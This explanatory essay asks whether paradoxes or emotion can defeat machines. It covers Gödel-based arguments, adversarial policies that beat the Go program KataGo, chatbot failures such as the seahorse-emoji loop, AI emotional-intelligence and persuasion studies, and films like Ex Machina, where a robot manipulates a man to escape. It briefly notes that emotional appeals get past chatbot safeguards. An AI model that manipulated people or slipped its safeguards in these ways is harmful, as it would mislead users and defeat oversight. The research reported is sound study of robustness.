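Lucas responded by asking the mechanist whether the machine would affirm its own G. If it would, it is inconsistent and not a plausible model of a mind. If it would not, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including G. The person then knows that G is true. Lucas said a mechanist who can't answer should go away and find out. But as he accepted, no general procedure decides whether such a system is consistent, so an honest mechanist may have to say "I don't know". It could still be true that some machine matches the mind.

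Lucas also argued that people have good informal reasons to believe they are consistent, and that we have to assume it to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true. Lucas himself gave the example of set theory, which in its original, intuitive form seemed obvious until it turned out to be inconsistent. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and the error in it went unnoticed for eleven years. Penrose replied to such examples by separating mistakes that mathematicians can correct from truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott found that notion too vague to support the argument, and the exchange remains unresolved.

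In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) questioned what it means to "see" that G is true. He imagined a machine called Maud. The theorem prevents her from proving her G by her own rules, but Lucas can't prove it by her rules either. He can only convince himself informally, and nothing in the theorem prevents Maud from doing the same, provided she doesn't count this as a proof.

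Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument as carefully as he could and found that it refutes only a combination of three claims about a machine:

- I can prove that the machine's system contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything the machine proves is something I can prove.
- The machine can prove everything I can prove.

Lucas rejects the last claim. Someone else could keep it, give up one of the others, and hold that a person may be a machine whose program is too complicated for that person to identify. Someone who doesn't know the program can't write down its G. Lucas answered that a mathematician could get help from colleagues, and that mechanism is an empty theory if the mechanist will not specify a machine. The demand for a specification seems too strong, because we can have good reason to think that a sealed clock contains some mechanism without being able to draw it. In *Satan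 stultified* (Lucas 2003), his rejoinder to Benacerraf, Lucas accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

Benacerraf's paper ends with a difficulty that also affects Penrose's argument. It concerns the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence". If whatever I can prove is true, then I can't prove this sentence, because if I could, it would be true and so I couldn't. But I have just proved that I can't, which is the sentence itself. This contradiction arises without any assumption about machines, so the contradiction Penrose derived may come from his assumption that he knows his own reasoning to be sound, rather than from the assumption that he is a machine. Chalmers raised an objection of this kind, and Penrose has defended his argument in print.

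In *Minds, Machines and Godel*, a reply to Lucas's 1961 paper, C. H. Whiteley (1962) compared the argument to a conjuring trick, although he did not claim that minds are machines. He offered a sentence similar to G, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas, including a machine, can say so. On this view, G shows only that an outsider can sometimes state a truth that an insider can't.

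Lucas's defenders can reply that Whiteley's sentence is not arithmetic. Lucas dismissed the ordinary liar sentence as viciously circular, since nobody knows what it asserts until somebody has asserted it. He said Gödel avoided this problem by expressing provability in mathematical terms. Whiteley's sentence uses the loose word "assert". If Lucas were a known program, a logician could replace that word with a precise arithmetical one, but whether he is a program is the question in dispute.

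The philosopher Judson Webb posed a dilemma for Lucas, who claimed he could beat every machine. If Lucas has a reliable step-by-step method for doing so, a programmer can write it into a machine. If he has no such method, it is unclear why we should believe he will always succeed. Lucas answered that a person can get the hang of a style of argument without being able to reduce it to a program. He conceded that he could not prove this to a mechanist who accepts only proofs that a machine could carry out.

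### What a successful argument would prove

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that nobody can ever solve. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility. Krajewski (2020), a critic of both Lucas and Penrose, holds that the theorems do imply that people cannot prove their own consistency.

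Even if Lucas were right, G would be useless as a weapon. A theorem prover given its own G would search for a proof until it reached a time limit, then report that it had not found one. The hero would also need the machine's complete program to construct G, and Lucas granted that working out the sentence for a machine as complicated as a mind might be beyond any single mathematician. A second computer could also do the hero's job. Standard set theory proves that basic arithmetic is consistent, and from this it proves the G of basic arithmetic, so a computer that uses set theory can prove a sentence that a computer limited to basic arithmetic cannot.

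The limit also doesn't affect most of what a fictional machine does to its victims. HAL doesn't need to prove his own consistency to lock an astronaut out of the ship, and a chess program can beat a logician who has found a sentence it can't prove. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects, including most of arithmetic.

Lucas also left room for artificial minds. Turing had speculated that machines might change in kind once they became complex enough, as a nuclear pile does at its critical size. Lucas replied that if a construction of valves and relays became unpredictable even in principle, and answered its Gödel question correctly, it would no longer count as a machine, and its builders would have created a mind. A program on an ordinary digital computer would not qualify, because its rules still determine every step. Such a mind would not have the weakness Lucas found in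 machines, so his argument would give people no advantage over it.

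## Inputs that do break present AI systems

Some inputs do make strong AI programs fail badly, though a Gödel sentence would not stop a chess program. Researchers call an input adversarial if somebody chose it to make an AI system fail. It can be a slightly altered photograph, a passage of text or, in a board game, a series of legal moves. The best-documented example comes from Go, where a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat a program that outplays every professional.

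### A bad player that beats a champion

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves for any position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations. Users measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

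*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. The attacker started from random numbers, played against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. An untrained attacker would never beat KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with an early, weaker version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

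The first trick to emerge involved passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker arranged its stones so that KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

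They repeated the training against the repaired version, and the attacker learned a different trick. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of such a game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take a good home computer more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also took five lost games back to the last point at which KataGo could have won and gave it a billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five.

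The attacker is nevertheless a poor player. After a month on an online Go server and more than 2,300 games against the public, it had a novice's ranking. As in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. Stories in which a paradox defeats a machine are right that great strength in normal play does not protect it in situations unlike those it trained on.

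Such weaknesses are harder to find than the stories suggest. Cary Harmon bets that he can disable the Brain within a minute. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. Finding the ring trick took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

### A person learns the trick

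Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, at the time the strongest program that players could challenge on the server.

The *Financial Times* broke the news in February 2023. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on a Go forum, began on 18 February with congratulations and a complaint that the newspaper had not made clear which program Pelrine had beaten. It was JBXKata005, somebody else's customised version of KataGo, though PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* called it simply KataGo. Pelrine also beat the standard KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, with each searching 100,000 visits per move. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site, quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult"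 to learn.

Go players offset a difference in strength by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. Pelrine gave JBXKata005 nine extra stones and still won. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent.

Without the trick, the best human player needs a head start. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He took them because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He lost the first game after an unusual second move by KataGo made a month of preparation useless, though he thought the move lost the program about a point. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that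 he won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, but would not claim he could win consistently.

The world's best player received a two-stone handicap from KataGo, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew the trick, gave it nine stones. They played different versions of KataGo, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Pelrine's wins show how serious the flaw was, but they are little evidence of how well people play Go.

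Attacks on the Go program KataGo point to one human advantage. Ordinary players can easily learn to notice and defend a ring of stones in danger, while KataGo kept losing rings even after training on many examples. But the comparison is one-sided, because nobody can play against a frozen copy of a person for months to search for blind spots, and people might have equally strange ones.

### Repairs that half work

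David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new network beat the original attacker in 94% of games even without search. The team then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits by forming the ring in a different part of the board.

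*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, training a new attacker against each one once it was finished. The first was Wu's method, which he had continued and extended. The second was nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind large language models. KataGo's type mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it judged the safety of a group by a local method that broke down on large groups.

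| Version of the Go program | Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
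| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds against attackers | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Researchers' own transformer | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attack both differ. More search does help the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports that the December 2023 attacker won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer result counts against Wu's explanation, and the researchers now suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may never have a reason to build or attack such rings.

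Every attack in the table uses a ring, but Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness. One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, at 512 visits, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

It is easy to defend against an attack that stays the same, but attackers can change their methods. The repairs do make attacks harder, and the researchers think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might remove the weakness completely. Work on blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which also warns that Go networks in general remain weak at handling very large groups. The KataGo training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, too recently for them to be included in the tests above.

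### Chatbots that do not stop

Language models have failed in ways that look more like the television endings. In September 2025 people noticed that ChatGPT mishandled requests for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), an unofficial test page, traces the trend to a 6 September post about GPT-5, which was then new. The chatbot would announce the emoji, print a horse or a unicorn, apologise and try again, repeatedly. A Qwen model printed a parrot and then a coral before stating that no seahorse emoji exists.

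*Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post on the episode, relays an explanation. Before each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), a language model builds up an internal pattern for what should come next, and the last step picks the token that matches the pattern best. Here the pattern is something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token fits, so the last step picks a near neighbour such as a horse. The model cannot delete the horse, which becomes part of the text it has to continue. The most likely continuation of a wrong emoji is a correction, which fails because there is still no matching token.

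Many people also remember a seahorse emoji, so the false belief probably came from human writing. Not every chatbot looped. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there was no such emoji, and that Gemini referred to discussions of the problem on TikTok and Reddit. Despite the headline, ChatGPT kept producing text.

A question with a piece missing can also produce far too much text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, wrote 990 questions that nobody could answer:

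- 50 formulas with undefined letters, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 simple word problems with the wrong question attached, so that a story about cookies ended by asking about pencils
- 582 somewhat harder word problems with one necessary number removed
- 58 competition problems with one necessary condition removed

They gave these to ordinary language models and to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted the tokens in each response and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the response pointed out the gap instead of inventing an answer.

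On the 582 problems with a missing number, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average, against 1,226 for the complete versions, and pointed out the gap only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens either way and pointed out the gap 46.9% of the time. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", R1 worked for several minutes and answered 2. The paper compares this to Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that calculates for ages before answering that the meaning of life, the universe and everything is 42. That story is closer to what happened than stories in which an android explodes. Reasoning models often mentioned the missing information early in their working, then went back to the question and guessed at what the user might have meant.

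The paper concludes that ordinary models cope much better, but this is truer of the length of their answers than of their ability to spot the gap. They caught only about half of the missing numbers. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did slightly better than any ordinary model at 55.7%, with answers a quarter as long as R1's. Long answers therefore seem to depend on how a developer trains a model, rather than being unavoidable in reasoning models. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so they are several generations old by late 2026, and the percentages should not be taken to describe current chatbots.

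In late 2024, users discovered that the ChatGPT app stopped with an error message instead of printing any of six people's names. Willison, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that many of the six had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, and that programmers who used OpenAI's models directly did not have the problem. This suggests that the cause was a filter around the model, an ordinary rule-following program. The error ended only the current reply, and the user could start another.

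Some inputs that get past chatbots' safeguards rely on emotional appeals. Companies search for such inputs before release, partly by using other programs to generate many attempts. When one works, the model typically gives a fluent answer to a request it should have refused. This can be more dangerous than a crash, because the operator gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### A dog, a pig or a loaf of bread

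*The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), an animated comedy, adapts the paradox device to machine learning. Robots are rounding up all of humanity, but they malfunction whenever they see the Mitchell family's pug because they can't tell whether it is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread.

Real image classifiers do make mistakes of this kind, but close scores don't make them break down. A classifier scores every label on its list, and the software reports the top-scoring one. If a pug gets 40% for dog, 35% for pig and 25% for loaf, the answer is "dog". A developer can add a rule that sends close cases to a person. Like the androids in *I, Mudd*, the robots would break down only if an engineer had built in a need to settle the question.

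Errors that an AI makes without hesitation are more troubling. In 2014 researchers at Google added a faint speckle to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but a classifier labelled the new picture a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. The researchers had calculated the speckle to cause such an error, whereas the Mitchells' pug confuses the robots by chance. People do find some real weaknesses by chance, as they did with the seahorse.

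In the film, the same dog works on every robot, which is realistic because copies of a program share its flaws. Older stories explained such shared failures with a central computer. A flaw can also carry over to programs by other developers. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat, without any training against them.

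## The machine undone by love or feeling

In some stories the machine's defeat depends on feeling, unlike in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, where the robots lose because of the way they sort pictures. Some machines lack feeling, while others acquire it and then either destroy themselves or join the human side. Both kinds of story suggest that people have a strength that calculation can't match, but they make different assumptions about it.

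### Machines that cannot feel

In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), the computer Alpha 60 rules a city that has outlawed emotion. The authorities execute a man because he wept when his wife died, and they strike so many words from the dictionary that Natacha, the daughter of the computer's inventor, has never learned what "love" means. A secret agent, Lemmy Caution, baffles Alpha 60 with a riddle that calls for poetry instead of calculation. He warns the computer that solving the riddle would destroy it, because it would have become like him. Caution shoots the inventor and drives away with Natacha, who manages to tell him that she loves him.

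The original *Star Trek* series contrasted logic with feeling every week. Captain Kirk's science officer, Spock, has a human mother and a father from Vulcan, whose people live by logic and suppress their emotions. The ship's doctor, McCoy, constantly argues with him on behalf of feeling. The online essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* treats their arguments as a conflict between humanity and machine logic, an opposition too sharp for all but the most simplified discussions of computers.

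The episode *The Galileo Seven* (1967) puts Spock in command of a shuttle that makes an emergency landing on an unknown planet. He orders a display of superior weapons, expecting the inhabitants to run away, but they attack. Two of the crew die under his command. Later, with the repaired shuttle running out of time, he dumps the remaining fuel and ignites it so that the *Enterprise* might see the flare. The gamble works, and Kirk tries to make him admit that he acted out of emotion.

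Keeping the fuel would only have postponed the crew's deaths, while lighting it gave them a small chance of rescue, so a program that compared the two options would have lit it too. In *Spock and the Myth of "Emotion Versus Logic"*, Asher-Perrin (2019) nonetheless agrees with Kirk that a choice "couched in emotion" saved the party, though the essay's main point is that emotion and reason work together.

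### Machines that learn to love

In Kurt Vonnegut's story *EPICAC* (1950), a mathematician who runs a military computer at night wants to marry a colleague, Pat, who finds him unpoetic. He explains love and poetry to the machine, and it writes poems that he passes off as his own. Pat accepts him. But the machine has also fallen in love with her, and when he explains that she can't love a machine, it burns itself out overnight, leaving him enough anniversary poems for the next 500 years.

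In the *Star Trek* episode *Requiem for Methuselah* (1969), an immortal man named Flint has built an android companion, Rayna, and uses Kirk's attentions to awaken her emotions. She comes to love both men. When they fight over her, she can't choose without hurting one of them, and she collapses and dies. The robot in Asimov's *Liar!* breaks down over a similar dilemma, though it is bound by the First Law, which forbids harming humans, rather than by affection.

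Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) reverses this plot, as a man's feelings for a machine lead to his defeat. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether the robot Ava has a mind. Ava behaves as if she were attracted to Caleb, and he secretly reprograms the locks to free her. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She kills Nathan and escapes, leaving Caleb locked in. The film does not settle whether she felt anything for him.

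The stories on the human side rely on three claims:

- A being without emotion can't predict beings that have it.
- Nobody can decide well without emotion.
- A machine that gained feeling would side with us.

### Spock and the angry aliens

In *The Galileo Seven*, McCoy argues that feeling helps people predict how others will behave. When Spock protests that he isn't responsible for the aliens' unpredictability, McCoy replies, "They were perfectly predictable. To anyone with feeling."

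The writer and podcaster Julia Galef used this scene in a 2011 talk, which *Communicating rationality to the public* reproduces. She borrowed the term "Straw Vulcan" from TV Tropes, where it means a character whom a story presents as perfectly logical but who reasons badly, so that emotion appears to beat reason. The name plays on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view that someone presents because it is easy to refute.

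Galef distinguishes two senses of rationality. One is forming beliefs that match the world as closely as possible, and the other is choosing the actions most likely to achieve one's goals. Spock fails at both. He ignores repeated evidence that other people do not behave like Vulcans, and so makes a plan that gets people killed. Failing to foresee their anger is an error of reasoning because, as *Why Spock is Not Rational* points out, it is not logical to expect non-logical beings to act logically.

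McCoy's reply also weakens his own argument. If the aliens' anger was perfectly predictable, it followed a pattern, and an observer can learn a pattern without sharing the emotion behind it, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn what triggers one.

A better defence of McCoy draws on a theory in philosophy and psychology that we usually predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position and noticing what we would feel. Somebody without feelings would lack this shortcut. People with strong psychopathic traits, who feel little fear or guilt, offer some support, since psychologists have found that antisocial people tend to be worse at recognising fear in faces. Yet some people with these traits manipulate others skilfully, so a lack of feeling seems to make predicting people harder for a human being, but not impossible.

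The shortcut also fails when the other person is unlike us. Galef's example is Google Buzz, a social network that signed users up automatically and showed their closest email contacts to their other friends. A journalist blamed engineers who did not care about this kind of privacy and did not realise that other people would. In his headline, he called Google too rational. The engineers presumably had ordinary feelings, and their mistake was relying on those feelings to predict other people's.

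### Four abilities that the stories run together

McCoy's phrase "anyone with feeling" covers several abilities that can come apart:

- **Having an emotion** is being angry, sad or in love.
- **Recognising an emotion** is telling from someone's words, face or situation what they feel now.
- **Predicting an emotion** is telling what they would feel, and do, if something happened.
- **Producing an emotion** is causing it in somebody else.

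A film can make an audience cry, and a retailer's statistical model can predict which customers a price rise will annoy, though the film feels no sadness and the model no annoyance. So it is possible to predict or produce some emotions without having them. Whether AI systems can do either as well as people is an empirical question.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists test people's understanding of emotion with short scenarios and multiple-choice answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025. They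 compared the models' scores with those of the people who took the tests in the developers' original trials.

| Task | Average score, models | Average score, people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most effective action for somebody in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Choose the likeliest emotion, or its likeliest cause | 78% | 60% |
| Name the two emotions that a person in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
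| Choose two thoughts in response to one's own distress at work | 86% | 56% |
| Choose a response to another person's distress at work | 75% | 45% |

Across the five tests, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model beat the human average by a wide margin, and questions that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models.

The models' lead is more certain than its size. The human groups were mostly students and university staff. The questions for the first three tests in the table are available online, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Copyright protects the questions of the two workplace tests, and the models' lead was even larger there, at 30 points. But those two tests ask people what they would think or do themselves, so someone who honestly admits to brooding over an unfair boss loses marks, while a model has no such habits to report. On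 the test about one's own distress, random answers would average 50%, so the human score of 56% can hardly measure what people know about emotion.

Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new questions for all five tests. They gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who scored 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Separate raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not highly similar to any original. The new tests varied in quality, with one so easy that people averaged 93% and another much harder than the original.

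Writing a sensible new question takes more than remembering an old one, so this part of the study makes pure memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the tests, which came from Australia and Switzerland, used tidy situations whose right answers experts or psychological theory had fixed in advance. As Schlegel and colleagues point out, real conversations are often ambiguous, and a good listener also remembers past ones.

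Models have done worse on other tests. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts these scores with results from EmoBench, a 2024 test of understanding and applying emotional knowledge, on which models fell well short of people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' ability as divided across perception, cognition and interaction. A model can thus be good at identifying Alfonso's relief but worse at responding to him. Even so, the models of early 2025 would probably have warned Spock that a display of force might anger the aliens.

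### Replies that people find empathic

Empathy can mean understanding what another person feels or sharing the feeling. Studies of AI replies mostly measure whether a reader finds a text empathic, which is different from both. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models and a group of people with a background in psychology answered 101 posts from Reddit users seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71, and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The same paper cites a pooled estimate from 19 comparisons that favours AI by 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply would score above about 70% of the human ones. The title calls the AI replies "templatic" because they follow a template, which a reader of a single reply cannot notice.

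Most of these ratings come from people who weren't part of the conversation. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of research on patient care, found that nearly all the studies hid which replies came from AI, and that most used a single rating scale. The raters included medical students and people standing in for patients. In one study the patients heard the replies as audio, but the raters judged only the transcript. Such scores don't reflect tone of voice, touch or whether somebody stayed late to talk.

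Earlier research suggested that people value AI advice less once they believe an AI wrote it, but *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no such penalty. People may still accept the comfort without believing that the AI feels anything. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded chatbots' empathy as a simulation. One said that AI "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy". Another described having to fake themselves into believing in it to make it more comforting. Unlike McCoy, these users separate producing an emotion from having one.

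### Persuading strangers

Ava escapes her cell by changing what Caleb wants to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on whether AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

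The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The systems also outperformed 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching improved their results by one point, which could be chance.

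The machines' advantage had little to do with emotional insight. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims in each of its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

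Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to the idea that emotion defeats the machine. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points. At least between strangers typing to each other, human warmth did not make up for the AI's greater volume of argument.

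In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI about 21 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, yet participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for empathy and for stirring their emotions.

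When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A friend, or a person in the same room, might be more persuasive. Caleb spends days talking to Ava through a glass wall, and no experiment here tested anything similar. The results do rule out the assumption that having feelings guarantees people an advantage in moving others.

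### Deciding without emotion

Research on brain damage supports the second claim, about decisions, better than any story does. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Their memory, language and reasoning stayed largely intact, but their emotional reactions were dull, and their jobs and relationships failed. Galef retells Damasio's story of a patient who took about twenty minutes to choose between a pen and a wallet as a gift. The patient took the wallet, then left a message asking to come back the next day and swap it for the pen.

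Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the bodily feeling that follows becomes linked to that kind of option. The next time the option comes up, a trace of the feeling returns and marks it as dangerous, often before any conscious reasoning, which leaves fewer options to think about. A patient without such markers has to reason through all of them.

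His colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which players draw from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 behind after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 ahead over the same number. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while many of the patients kept returning to the losing ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

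Critics have challenged each step. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so an unconscious bodily signal may not be needed to explain the choices. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks start with large wins, so players have to unlearn a first impression. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of injury played normally, which suggests that the patients' difficulty may lie in changing their minds. Other researchers found that people whose nerves no longer produce normal bodily reactions could still do well at the game.

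Feeling can also make decisions worse. Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win and nothing for a loss. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best policy. Healthy players bet in fewer than 60% of rounds and bet less often after losing. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain bet in more than 80% and earned more.

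The evidence suggests that people usually need emotion to run their lives, though it misleads them in some situations. This doesn't mean that a machine needs it. A person with a damaged brain has lost part of a system that evolved to work as a whole, whereas an engineer can give a machine some other way to value its options. The Go program KataGo uses its estimated chance of winning to value moves, a function Damasio assigns to somatic markers in people. A program that rates a pen and a wallet equally can choose whichever is listed first.

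*The Cognitive Science of Star Trek*, an opinion piece by Jag Bhalla in Scientific American, relays the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that feeling is a form of thinking, a fast way of processing information that can be apt or inept. If that is right, a machine could do this processing whether or not it felt anything.

Galef also argues that we need emotion because reasoning can't supply its own goals. Somebody who cared about no outcome more than any other would have no reason to do anything, however well they reasoned. This is a good objection to Spock's ideal of life without feeling, but it shows only that a machine needs some goal. A chess program's goal, checkmate, comes from its programmer.

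The Straw Vulcan also refuses to make a judgment without enough information, a bad habit that writers attribute to logic. In *The Immunity Syndrome*, when a giant space amoeba appears, Spock declines to offer an analysis because he has too little information. Galef argues that gathering information takes time, and sometimes people die in the meantime, so a good reasoner weighs the harm of waiting against the value of knowing more. Any chess program that plays against the clock makes a similar trade-off between thinking longer and saving time.

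### Whose side a feeling machine would take

Stories in which a machine gains feeling usually select which feeling it gains. EPICAC and Rayna both feel self-sacrificing love, but love attaches to particular people. EPICAC's love for Pat gives it no reason to care about anyone else. The home computer in *Electric Dreams* is jealous before it is generous. The supercomputer in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* has plenty of feeling, chiefly hatred of the people it torments.

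*Star Trek* has its own counterexample in *The Ultimate Computer* (1968), in which the inventor Richard Daystrom builds the M-5, a computer that takes over the running of the ship and turns murderous. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, this happens because Daystrom gave it his own unstable emotional make-up. Kirk then persuades it that it has committed murder, and it shuts itself down. The M-5's feelings produce both the killing and the remorse, so a viewer could conclude either that emotion makes a machine dangerous or that it restrains one.

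Human sympathy has a history that a machine would not share. Evolution favoured some concern for others because our ancestors raised helpless young and lived in groups whose members depended on one another. Even so, people with normal emotions have fought wars and kept slaves. Developers can try to train an AI system to treat people well, and its training text contains a great deal of human kindness to imitate, along with plenty of spite. If the training succeeds, the system will treat people well because of the particular dispositions it acquired, since having feelings does not guarantee kindness.

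It is an open question whether any present AI system feels anything, and no accepted test settles it. Some philosophers think feeling depends on how a system processes information, in which case a computer might have it. Others think it requires a living body. A language model's own statements are weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing would produce fluent sentences about grief whether or not it felt any.

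Whether language models feel anything doesn't settle whether emotion could defeat them. If they feel nothing, they still choose the right answers about Alfonso, write replies that strangers find kind and raise more money than canvassers, so a lack of feeling would not make them easy to outwit. If they do feel something, we can't learn which feelings a real machine would have, or toward whom, from the M-5, Ellison's supercomputer or EPICAC, because all three are fictional.

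As in the stories, emotional and social appeals can change what real chatbots do. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* cites a finding by Li and colleagues that emotionally charged prompts improved several models' performance on tasks. This is probably because, in the text that models learn from, people respond differently to urgent or distressed requests, and the models continue the pattern.

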